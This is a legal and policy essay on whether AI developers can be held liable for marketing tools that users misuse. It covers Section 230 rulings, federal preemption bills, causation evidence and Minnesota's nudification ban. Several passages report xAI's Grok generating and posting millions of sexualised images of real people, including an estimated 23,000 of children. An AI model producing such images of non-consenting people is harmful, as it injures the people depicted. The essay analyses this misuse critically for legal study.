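The most direct ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns scam advertisements. Investors said they had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up cheap shares and then sell their own. The advertisements on Facebook and Instagram showed well-known business figures, including Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, apparently promoting an investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The investors alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's AI tool, Advantage+ Creative, to generate some of the text and images.

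Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 on March 24, 2026. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false claims without the fraudsters' input, but held that the language it generated was "still the creation of Meta" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). The classmate needs a very similar ruling, because the student's request inspired the fake nude but the tool produced the picture.

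On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs said fraudsters had used their likenesses in scam advertisements that falsely claimed they endorsed certain investments. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, but not that its AI had helped to create them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the fraudsters alone had chosen the false content and Meta's tools for distributing it were neutral. The Third Circuit had taken a less protective view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech. But even under Seeborg's view, a company that generates content has less protection than one that only spreads it.

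*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that Seeborg was only ruling on a motion to dismiss. The investors then lost in June because a federal statute bars most state-law class actions over false statements about securities. They had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements, but that argument brought their case within the statute. The classmate would not have this problem because a fake nude does not involve securities.

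Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content. Its examples are *Bouck* and *Forrest v. Meta*, another case about scam advertisements, so the trend rests on few decisions.

None of the reported rulings against xAI decides the question. When the Tennessee teenagers sued, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified their case as a possible test. Technology companies have traditionally argued that they only host what users make, but a Toronto lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal thinks "that defense is falling apart". He is probably right about pictures that Grok makes and posts from its own account. X would have a much better defence if a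 user posted a picture made with another company's tool.

An appeals court ruling may take longer because of *California v. Meta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that a company cannot appeal at once when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services will now face long and expensive lawsuits over their users' speech. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical. Both have a point about small companies, which may settle cases they would eventually have won. For the classmate, this means a developer sued in federal court in California might have to hand over internal documents before any appeals court considers whether it is immune.

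### When a marketing claim falls under Section 230

In September 2026, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a proposed class action over Google's advertising, even though the advertisements were Google's own words. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised its Google Play app store as safe while allowing large numbers of apps used for "pig butchering" scams, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. In these scams, a fraudster befriends someone online and gradually persuades them to put money into a fake investment. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint.

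The Ninth Circuit has allowed several claims based on a company's own promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details. She said that a Yahoo executive promised to have them removed, and that Yahoo then did nothing for about two months. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, because deciding whether to remove a profile is what a publisher does. But Section 230 did not bar a claim based on the promise, because Yahoo had taken on that obligation voluntarily.

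In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to scam advertisements based contract claims on a commitment in Meta's terms to act against harmful conduct. The Ninth Circuit let those claims continue but held that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' negligence and unfair competition claims. A contract claim that gets past Section 230 may still fail. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg dismissed one because he read Meta's terms as describing what it hoped to do about fraud, without promising any concrete steps.

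A third case involved Yolo, an app that let teenagers on Snapchat send each other anonymous messages and promised to ban and identify anyone who harassed others. Carson Bride, who was 16, killed himself in 2020 after receiving abusive messages, and his family said the company had ignored requests for help. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed the misrepresentation claims to proceed because Yolo had made a specific promise and allegedly broken it. It held that Section 230 barred the claims that the app's design was defective, since they were really complaints about what other users had posted.

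The main difference between these cases and the Google case seems to be what the company promised. Yahoo and Yolo allegedly said what they themselves would do about a particular kind of abuse. A claim that an app store is safe is much vaguer, and it was false only if other people's apps were dangerous. A judge can therefore see the lawsuit against Google as an attempt to make it screen those apps better. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that Google could have avoided liability without removing any apps, by not calling the store safe. They may do better if they find a more specific statement, such as a promise to check every investment app before listing it.

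A court may also look at what the plaintiff is actually complaining about. In September 2025, Judge Edward Davila let consumer protection claims under other states' laws, not California's, proceed against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games in their app stores, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025). Those claims survived because they were about processing payments for allegedly illegal gambling. Davila held that Section 230 did bar liability for hosting and promoting the games, as Meta (2026) notes in its appeal brief. He allowed an immediate appeal, and in July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs (Iorio, McBrien and Davis, *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

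The classmate's wrongful marketing claim is easier to separate from other people's content than the claim against Google, because the developer was promoting a tool it had built. That advantage depends on who made the picture. If a court decided that the picture was entirely the student's content, the developer could argue that the classmate was using the slogan to hold it liable for what the student had made. If the court followed *Bouck* instead, Section 230 would probably protect neither the slogan nor the picture.

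The governments suing xAI face less risk, because they allege that Grok itself made the images. Their safest deception claim concerns X's January 2026 announcement about @Grok's edits, which was a specific statement about the company's own conduct. X's statement of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation is more like Google's assurance, at least where it concerns pictures that users made elsewhere.

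Evidence of how a product was marketed can help a design claim only if Section 230 allows the claim. In March 2026, a Minnesota judge let the state's case against TikTok continue because it was about features "designed to facilitate known harm", not specific content, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). A claim that an image tool lacks a filter is harder to separate from content than a claim about an addictive feature. The classmate's best argument would again be that the tool made the picture.

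### *Garcia*, and whether output is speech or a product

In *Garcia*, the case about the 14-year-old who used Character A.I., the developer did not invoke Section 230, according to the website AI Standard of Care. It argued instead that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. A developer that calls its chatbot's output its own protected speech will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided that output, as Section 230 requires.

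Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not persuaded that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). Her reasoning leaves room for a better explanation in a later case. People can read a chatbot's answers as ideas, and a court might protect their right to do so even if the software means nothing by them.

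Under Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas, the image tool's missing filter would count as a design choice, though the pictures might be expression. The unfair trade practices claim in *Garcia* did not depend on that distinction, because the mother alleged that the company had misled users about what its characters were. A claim about promotion can therefore go forward even if a court later decides that software isn't a product.

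In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the mother and with families in several other cases. No jury considered the mother's allegations, and no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in her case. Other judges may follow that reasoning, but they don't have to.

### Proposals to override state law

Congress could still create an immunity, or change which state claims people can bring. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The most important question for a claim like the one in *Soto* is whether a bill leaves state consumer protection law in force.

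In 2025, the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and two senators then negotiated a shorter version that would have exempted general laws, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Under that version, a claim over the image tool's slogan might have survived, but only after a dispute about how much of a burden it placed on AI. The Senate voted 99 to one to remove the whole ban.

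In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to propose a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so state laws against unfair trade practices remained in force. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preserve general fraud and consumer protection laws, but also that it stop states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. The second recommendation is closer to the gunmakers' immunity under the PLCAA than anything in Section 230 is. If Congress adopted both, it would have to say which one controlled when a state consumer law penalised a developer for promoting misuse.

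In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the proposal targets state laws related to AI development. A safety group criticized the draft, saying it would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

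An override limited to AI development should not affect a general law about selling. It might do more harm to design claims, because developers could argue that a verdict over a missing filter regulates how they build AI. The classmate's case would then depend more on the slogan.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would help the classmate only if she could sue under it. If only officials could enforce it, and the override also covered negligence claims, she would be worse off than she is now.

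Cigarette cases show how much the wording of an override matters. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court used that clause to strike down Massachusetts rules that kept cigarette advertisements away from schools, which the state had issued under its law against unfair and deceptive practices. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court voted five to four to let smokers sue under Maine's unfair trade practices statute over advertisements for "light" cigarettes, because the duty not to deceive is general rather than based on smoking and health. By analogy, the claims against xAI for promoting its product as safe would be more likely to survive an override than a claim that "spicy mode" was unfair.

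Statutes that name guns fit most easily within the PLCAA's predicate exception, but under most of these overrides, statutes that name AI would be the most likely to be preempted. A law such as Minnesota's ban on AI nudification would be at greater risk of preemption than Connecticut's general statute. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to block the Minnesota ban while xAI challenges it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)).

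### Proposals to shield developers or make them pay

Some bills would shield developers in particular situations. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. The Act would not affect the classmate, because the student was not using the image tool professionally. Ball's proposed safe harbour would not affect consumer protection law, but lawmakers could extend certification to other kinds of harm and shield certified developers from the laws that cover those harms.

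Other bills would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring federal claims for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It would also let states keep stronger protections, so a claim under an unfair trade practices statute could continue alongside the federal one. Under the Act, the classmate would no longer have to prove that software is a product. The warranty claim would help her less, because the developer kept its promise to make what others won't.

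Hawley had earlier proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity for what their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked it in the Senate, according to Fortune (2025). The bill would have settled the main uncertainty in the classmate's case without affecting state consumer law. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes recover between $150,000 and $250,000 from individuals who knowingly produce or distribute them, as Baldocchi describes. It would give the classmate a stronger claim against the student, but the student would still have no money to pay damages.

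None of these proposals has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between state laws.

### If no immunity applies

Without an immunity, the classmate does not need an exception, so she would not have to prove that the developer knowingly broke a statute "applicable" to selling AI. She could also sue directly over the missing filter, so she has less need to rely on advertising than the Sandy Hook families did.

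She would still have to prove every element of her claim, which could be hard because her injury is mostly distress, software may not count as a product and the slogan was true. The investors in *Bouck* overcame the Section 230 defense but still lost, and a classmate who based her claim on the slogan could do the same if she had no evidence that it influenced the student.

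## Whether the marketing caused the misuse

If the classmate in the fake-nude example sues over the developer's slogan, she has to show that the student came across it, that it changed what he did, and that her injury followed from that change.

The hardest part is proving what he would have done otherwise. Suppose he already wanted a fake nude of her, and two rival systems had refused to make one. He may have learned from the slogan where to get one, even though it didn't give him the idea. The slogan was a cause of the harm if he would otherwise have given up, but probably not if he would have found another undressing app the same evening. It could also have made the harm worse without causing all of it, for example by leading him to a tool that made a more realistic picture.

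### Who has to prove the connection

Private plaintiffs usually still have to prove causation when they sue under a consumer statute. In Connecticut, they must have lost money or property "as a result of" the unfair practice, according to *Soto* (text from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project). The opinion cites a scholar's explanation that such rules stop people who have lost nothing from suing on the public's behalf over any deceptive advertisement they notice.

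Attorneys general have more freedom. The FTC has found violations where advertising was likely to lead to physical injury, even if the company had sold nothing. The FTC had to show that the advertising tended to encourage dangerous behaviour, but didn't have to show that a particular child had copied that behaviour.

Victims of the Burke School shooting sued gunmakers under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, and Virginia is now using the same law against xAI. In his dissent in the gun case, Quattlebaum points out that the victims must show that the violation injured them. But the state can seek penalties from xAI without identifying any user who read a post about spicy mode. If it also wanted money for the people harmed, it would need some evidence of who lost what and why.

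### The evidence about the Sandy Hook killer

The families in *Soto* tried to connect Adam Lanza to the rifle's marketing partly through video games. According to Palmer's summary of the complaint, Lanza devotedly played shooting games that featured versions of the Bushmaster rifle, and he used techniques from them to make the attack deadlier. The families claimed that without the marketing and the games, the attack would have been less lethal, if it had happened at all.

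Their lawyer, Josh Koskoff, thought two rifle magazines that Lanza had dropped on a classroom floor showed the connection. Lanza had taped them together for faster reloading, and the *Call of Duty* games depict magazines taped this way as a useful accessory. According to MEL Magazine, Koskoff said Remington "may not have known him, but they'd been courting him for years".

The taped magazines are decent evidence that Lanza had learned from the games, although soldiers use the same trick. They are much weaker evidence that Remington's marketing had influenced him. Smoking Gun's *Remington's Secret Video Game Marketing Plan* quotes a memo in which Remington's parent company described games as a primary way for young people to encounter guns, and hoped that placing its products in them would "create brand preference among the next generation". In 2009, Remington agreed to put its Adaptive Combat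 Rifle in a *Call of Duty* game. But Lanza used a different rifle, and the memo is evidence only of what the company wanted.

The plan may not have sold many rifles. The Adaptive Combat Rifle became one of the most popular weapons in the series, but Bearing Arms' *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree* (2023), an article on a pro-gun website, says this popularity did not lead to real sales. The company had also recalled the rifle over a design flaw, so poor sales don't by themselves show that the advertising failed. Even if the advertising sold few rifles, it could still have influenced one unusual customer.

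Remington maintained that no evidence linked its marketing to the shooting, according to WHYY's *Sandy Hook families settle for $73M with gun maker Remington*, and the settlement did not resolve that question.

### The tracing dispute in *Lowy*

In *Lowy*, the Burke School case, the judges disagreed about how much of this connection a victim must allege at the start of a lawsuit. A plaintiff in federal court must allege an injury that is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. The trial judge thought the advertising must have had a "determinative or coercive effect" on the gunman. King, writing for the majority, held that a "predictable effect" is enough and that the complaints satisfied both tests.

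King relied on several allegations. The gunman had called himself "an AR-15 aficionado" on Wikipedia. He had bought weapons and accessories from online shops, where he would have seen the defendants' products and advertisements, and had apparently searched for instructions on assembling them. He owned other weapons but chose the defendants' products for the attack. Some of their advertisements also resembled the sniper-style shooting he carried out. From this, the plaintiffs alleged "upon information and belief" that the marketing had influenced him. Lawyers use that phrase when they think something is true but do not yet have proof.

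The complaint included 35 pages of advertisements, but Quattlebaum objected that the plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had seen any of them or visited any of the companies' websites. Quattlebaum also pointed out that the plaintiffs alleged the marketing influenced the gunman while he was "researching and planning" the shooting, by which time he must already have decided to commit it.

The timing objection works against a claim that advertising inspired the attack, but not against a claim that it led an already determined killer to a deadlier weapon, which was one of Palmer's two theories in *Soto*. The same distinction applies to advertising an uncensored mode, since many of its worst users will have decided to do harm before they see any promotion.

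The majority was more sympathetic to the plaintiffs about missing evidence. King noted that the companies control their own mailing lists and social media accounts, and that the police hold other records, so the plaintiffs could hardly know yet what the gunman had seen. Quattlebaum answered that they could have hired investigators or sued the gunman's estate. One plaintiff had asked the FBI for its records, but her request was mostly about weapons and did not ask about the gunman's online activity. In Quattlebaum's view, a plaintiff cannot demand a company's files based on a guess. This is a fair concern when a lawsuit names more than a dozen companies, but a strict rule would give the most protection to a company that alone has the evidence.

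In their petition to the Supreme Court, the gunmakers' lawyers, Murphy and colleagues, argued that thousands of people saw the same posts and did not attempt mass murder. The posts could still have had an effect, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. But the plaintiffs will need more evidence than proof that the gunman saw the posts, and King decided only that they could try to find that evidence.

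### What the Grok counts show

The best-known figures on AI misuse after a promotion come from two counts of the images Grok posted on X. One comes from a New York Times review, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The other comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
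|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 (nine days) | December 29 to January 8 (eleven days) |
| Images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1 to 7, using two AI models, with some checked by hand | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
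| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The two percentages measure different things, so they do not conflict. The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious estimate. CCDH counted everyone, and included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images met CCDH's definition. With a random sample of that size, chance would rarely move the result by more than one percentage point. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

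Both groups judged only what a picture showed. They did not check whether the person in it was real or had consented, so their totals are not counts of victims. Some users surely made pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

On December 31, Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, or about 35,000 a day. Over the next nine days, it averaged about 490,000 a day, 14 times as many.

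The timing fits the theory that Musk's posts set off the flood, but several other things had changed at about the same time. X had opened the tool to non-paying users on December 24. CTV News' *Musk's Grok created 3 million sexualized images, research says* links the flood to a new editing feature, which let people alter a photograph with a few words. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, also emphasised two factors other than promotion, Grok's ease of use and its place inside a large social network.

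Users could also copy each other, because Grok posted its images publicly. If imitation doubled the daily number of images every day, it would rise from 35,000 to 560,000 in four days, even without promotion by Musk.

The rise may even have begun before his posts. CCDH's total covers two more days than the Times's and is about 200,000 images larger, which suggests around 100,000 images a day on December 29 and 30. That would be nearly three times the average for the nine days before the posts. But the groups collected their data separately, and a counting difference of less than 5% would be enough to explain the gap. The Times published a chart of daily counts, and exact figures for December 24 to 31 would be more useful than either total.

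The evidence from January 8 is also ambiguous. X limited Grok's image creation to paying users that day, and Conger and colleagues say the number of images fell significantly. Since people had already seen Musk's posts, this suggests that free access mattered a great deal. But by then governments were investigating and the abuse was notorious, which may have discouraged some users. The restriction was also incomplete, since people without subscriptions could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Free access cannot be the whole explanation either, because it began a week before the largest increase.

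In a civil case, a victim generally has to show that Musk's posts more likely than not caused the image that harmed them. They don't have to show that the posts explain the whole increase in images. If promotion multiplied the number of images by *R*, it caused a share of 1 − 1/*R*, which is more than half when *R* is greater than two. Some American courts reason this way about toxic chemicals, where nobody can tell which illnesses a chemical caused.

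If the posts explain the entire fourteenfold increase, they caused about 93% of the images. If free access, the editing feature and imitation would have produced 2.2 million images in those nine days anyway, the posts caused only half. Those other factors would then have produced a sevenfold increase on the previous nine days without the posts, so xAI can win on this point only if the posts mattered less than some critics assume, which is quite possible. These percentages apply only to an average image. A victim whose picture came from a user who had been digitally undressing strangers since Christmas would have a much weaker case.

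### Surveys and experiments on promotion

Researchers have studied the effect of names most directly in cars. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported a survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American car insurers fund. The drivers heard the names of driver-assistance systems, without the carmakers' names, and said what they thought would be safe while using them. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than about a third thought so for any other name, even though all the systems required the driver to pay attention.

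The survey shows that people expect more from something called Autopilot, but the word alone may not be responsible, because many respondents would have recognised it from news stories or Musk's own claims. This matters less for a lawsuit about the marketing as a whole than for one about the name. A larger limitation is that people who call something safe in a telephone survey might not do it at 70 miles an hour.

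In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) told 90 people about the same system under one of two invented names. The "AutonoDrive" group's briefing stressed what the system could do, while the "DriveAssist" group heard more about its limits. People in the AutonoDrive group tended to overestimate the system and were more willing to do distracting things while using it. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it is still good evidence that a company's description of a product can change how people expect to use it.

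Comparisons of real customers are harder to interpret. In another survey by the insurers' group, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) questioned about 600 regular users of three systems. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise ranked highest even though "Autopilot" is the more suggestive name. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, and Cadillac advertised it that way, so its users' confidence may have come from the design, the advertising or the kind of person who buys a Cadillac.

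All of this research is about people who misunderstand a product, and the student did not misunderstand this one. None of it tested whether a name can encourage deliberate misuse by suggesting that the developer approves or that other people misuse the product the same way.

Research on gun advertising mostly describes the advertisements. In *Targeted Advertising* (2020), for instance, Yamane, Yamane and Ivory studied advertisements in *Guns* magazine from 1955 to 2019 and found a shift from hunting and sport towards self-defence and carrying concealed weapons. Advertisers might have changed gun owners' interests or followed them, and this kind of study cannot show which. It also cannot show whether the advertisements made readers more likely to shoot anyone. Testing that with an experiment would be unethical, and mass shootings are so rare, and gun advertising so common, that any effect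 would be very difficult to detect.

"Nudify" services, which remove clothes from photographs, are a closer comparison for an uncensored mode. Graphika (2023), a company that analyses social networks, reported in *A Revealing Picture* that 34 of these services attracted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Spam links to them on sites such as Reddit and X had risen by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. The services plainly thought that advertising brought in customers. But open image models had also improved rapidly, making the pictures cheaper and more convincing, so visitor numbers would probably have risen even without the spam.

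Referral data are better evidence because they show where visitors came from. In January 2025, the technology site 404 Media published *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. If nine out of ten visitors arrive through Instagram ads, it is hard to argue that advertising made no difference to who came. But without the ads, some of those visitors might have found a competitor, and others presumably left the site without making a picture. The site also has one obvious use, whereas a general image generator with a "spicy" setting might attract a quite different mix of people, for quite different reasons.

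### Records and tests that would settle it

A developer usually knows far more about its customers than a gunmaker does, because it deals with them directly. The image tool's servers may have recorded the link the student followed, the time he opened his account and every request he typed. If he clicked an advertisement carrying the slogan and asked for a fake nude two minutes later, the classmate has strong evidence that it brought him to the tool. If he followed a link from a friend, the slogan may not have influenced him at all.

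Evidence from other companies would help show what he would have done otherwise. Refusals from two rival systems an hour earlier would suggest he chose this tool because it produced what the others had refused to. An undressing app already on his phone would suggest he had an alternative. He could also testify about why he chose the tool, though he has an obvious reason to blame the developer.

The Grok victims could have even better evidence, because xAI owned X when the flood began. X probably has records of which posts it showed an account, and when. A court could order the company to check whether the user who altered the South Carolina woman's photograph had seen, liked or replied to Musk's bikini picture beforehand. Her lawyers should ask for these records early, because companies routinely delete old logs.

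For the flood as a whole, X may be able to measure the effect of Musk's posts using tests it has already run. Social networks often test changes to their feeds on randomly chosen groups of users. If one of X's tests happened to affect who saw Musk's posts, the groups would otherwise be comparable, and a difference in requests to undress people would be good evidence of what the posts did. Simply comparing users who saw the posts with users who did not would be misleading, since people who follow Musk closely may already be more inclined to use Grok. Even in a randomized test, users could copy people in the other group, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

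A developer could test whether a feature's name affects misuse by randomly showing new users a button labelled "No Limits" or "Adult content", with the same model behind both, and counting how many in each group tried to undress a photograph of a real person. It would block those requests in both groups, so the test would produce no fake nudes. If about 1% of users make such a request under "Adult content", around 7,700 people in each group would be enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. If the rate is only 0.1%, the test would need about 78,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 0.15%. A popular app could recruit that many quickly.

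A rise from 1% to 1.5% would matter to a regulator, because over a million users it means 5,000 more people trying to undress someone. The rise alone would not be enough for the classmate, because the label would account for only a third of the attempts and so probably would not have caused the one against her. She would also need something from the student's own records to show that the label had influenced him.

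## Laws that make marketing part of the test

If a law forbids advertising a tool for a harmful use, the seller breaks it by running the advertisement, and the state, or sometimes the victim, doesn't have to prove that the advertisement influenced anyone. But lawmakers then have to distinguish promoting the harmful use from promoting a capability that some customers will misuse. Congress has handled this in several ways for older technologies. The newest laws on AI nudity mostly avoid the problem because they depend on what a tool can do, regardless of what its developer calls it.

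### Digital locks, listening devices and drug pipes

Section 1201 of the federal copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, covers tools for getting round digital locks, such as the encryption on a film DVD. It bans selling a product that fits any one of three descriptions:

- It is "primarily designed or produced" to get round the lock.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
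- The seller, or someone working with the seller, has "marketed" it "for use in circumventing" the lock.

Under the last of these, marketing alone can make a sale unlawful. Suppose a company sells a video editor that can remove encryption, and nearly all its customers use it to edit home videos. The editor probably doesn't fit the first two descriptions. But if the company advertises it as a way to copy rented films, it fits the third, and anyone injured by the violation can sue. Changing the advertisement could make the editor lawful to sell again, but it wouldn't help with a program that only removes encryption, because the first two descriptions apply however the company markets it.

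Section 2512 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to advertise a device if the advertiser knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting calls, messages or conversations. A separate clause bans advertising any other device that can intercept communications "where such advertisement promotes the use of such device" for doing so secretly. A shop can therefore advertise a baby monitor to parents, but not as a way to secretly listen in on a spouse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

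Prosecutors used this section in 2014 against Hammad Akbar, whose company sold a phone app called StealthGenie. Once a customer had installed it on someone else's phone, it could secretly record calls and copy messages. According to the indictment, the company's business plan described the main market as people who suspected their partners of cheating. Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device, and the court fined him $500,000.

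The plan is strong evidence of whom the company wanted as customers. But Akbar admitted advertising a *known* interception device, an offence that covers products whose design makes them primarily useful for spying. His case therefore doesn't show how a court would treat a product with many innocent uses and one advertisement that promotes spying.

The federal drug-paraphernalia statute lets courts consider advertising as evidence. It criminalizes selling equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, but that test is hard to apply to a glass pipe that could hold tobacco or cannabis. The statute therefore lists factors a court may consider, including the item's instructions, how a shop displays it, "national and local advertising concerning its use", and whether it has legitimate uses.

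*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned an Iowa shop that advertised "Coke Kits". The Supreme Court held that whether an item is drug paraphernalia depends on its likely use, not on the seller's private intent. The seller must also know that customers are likely to use the item with drugs. An advertisement for a "Coke Kit" is good evidence of both the likely use and the seller's knowledge. This is close to treating marketing as evidence of a wrong rather than as a wrong in itself.

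In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a law about marketing was too vague to enforce. Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that displayed pipes near magazines about drugs, argued that it couldn't tell what those words covered. The Court held that a shop that deliberately displays its goods in a way that encourages drug use can tell that the words cover it. It also rejected a free-speech challenge, noting that a government may ban speech that proposes an illegal transaction.

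The decision is encouraging for anyone drafting a similar law about AI. But the ordinance required a licence and imposed only small fines, and the Court said that a law with criminal penalties might need clearer wording.

None of these statutes covers fake nudes, and a similar law for fake nudes would be harder to write. Secretly recording a phone call is a crime in itself, so an advertisement for doing it plainly promotes something illegal. The Take It Down Act punishes people for publishing fake nudes, but not for making one of an adult and keeping it. A developer that advertised "undress anyone" could therefore say that it was promoting the making of pictures, which the Act allows. Lawmakers who want to ban that advertisement should first decide whether making the picture is wrong. Minnesota and the European Union have each passed a law that applies as soon as a tool makes such a picture.

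### Minnesota's ban on nudification

In February 2026, a Minnesota House committee considered a bill on "nudification", which means using software to make a realistic image that exposes part of a real person's body. Three women told the committee that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them. One said he had done the same to more than 80 other women, and another said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt. Their testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The office says 197 of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill supported it.

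Minnesota's law, *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on August 1, 2026. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify a picture on a user's behalf. The ban applies only if the altered picture shows an "intimate part" that the original did not, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belonged to the person depicted.

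Minnesota defines "intimate part" broadly, to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, as Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* notes. A realistic picture that puts a fully clothed woman in a revealing bikini could therefore break the law. Minnesota's lawyers gave a similar example in court, in which AI depicts a clothed person in a swimming brief. The South Carolina woman who is suing xAI has a picture of this kind.

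The law also provides that "no person may advertise or promote" a service that performs the banned actions, which covers not only developers but also, for example, an influencer whom a developer pays to recommend its app. Whether an advertisement breaks this rule depends on what the tool can do, whatever the advertisement says. A developer whose tool can undress real people would break the rule even by advertising it for restoring family portraits. Falsely advertising a tool that lacks this ability with the slogan "undress anyone" would not break it.

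The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful "access, download, or use". Those are acts by users, so it is unclear how a court would calculate a penalty for an advertisement alone. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

A claim under this law would avoid several of the classmate's problems in the fake-nude example. The damages include "mental anguish or suffering", so she could recover for distress, which is most of her injury. She would not have to show that software is a product, that a safer design was feasible or that the student had seen the slogan. If she lived in Minnesota and the student had made the picture after the law took effect, she would mainly have to show that the tool made it.

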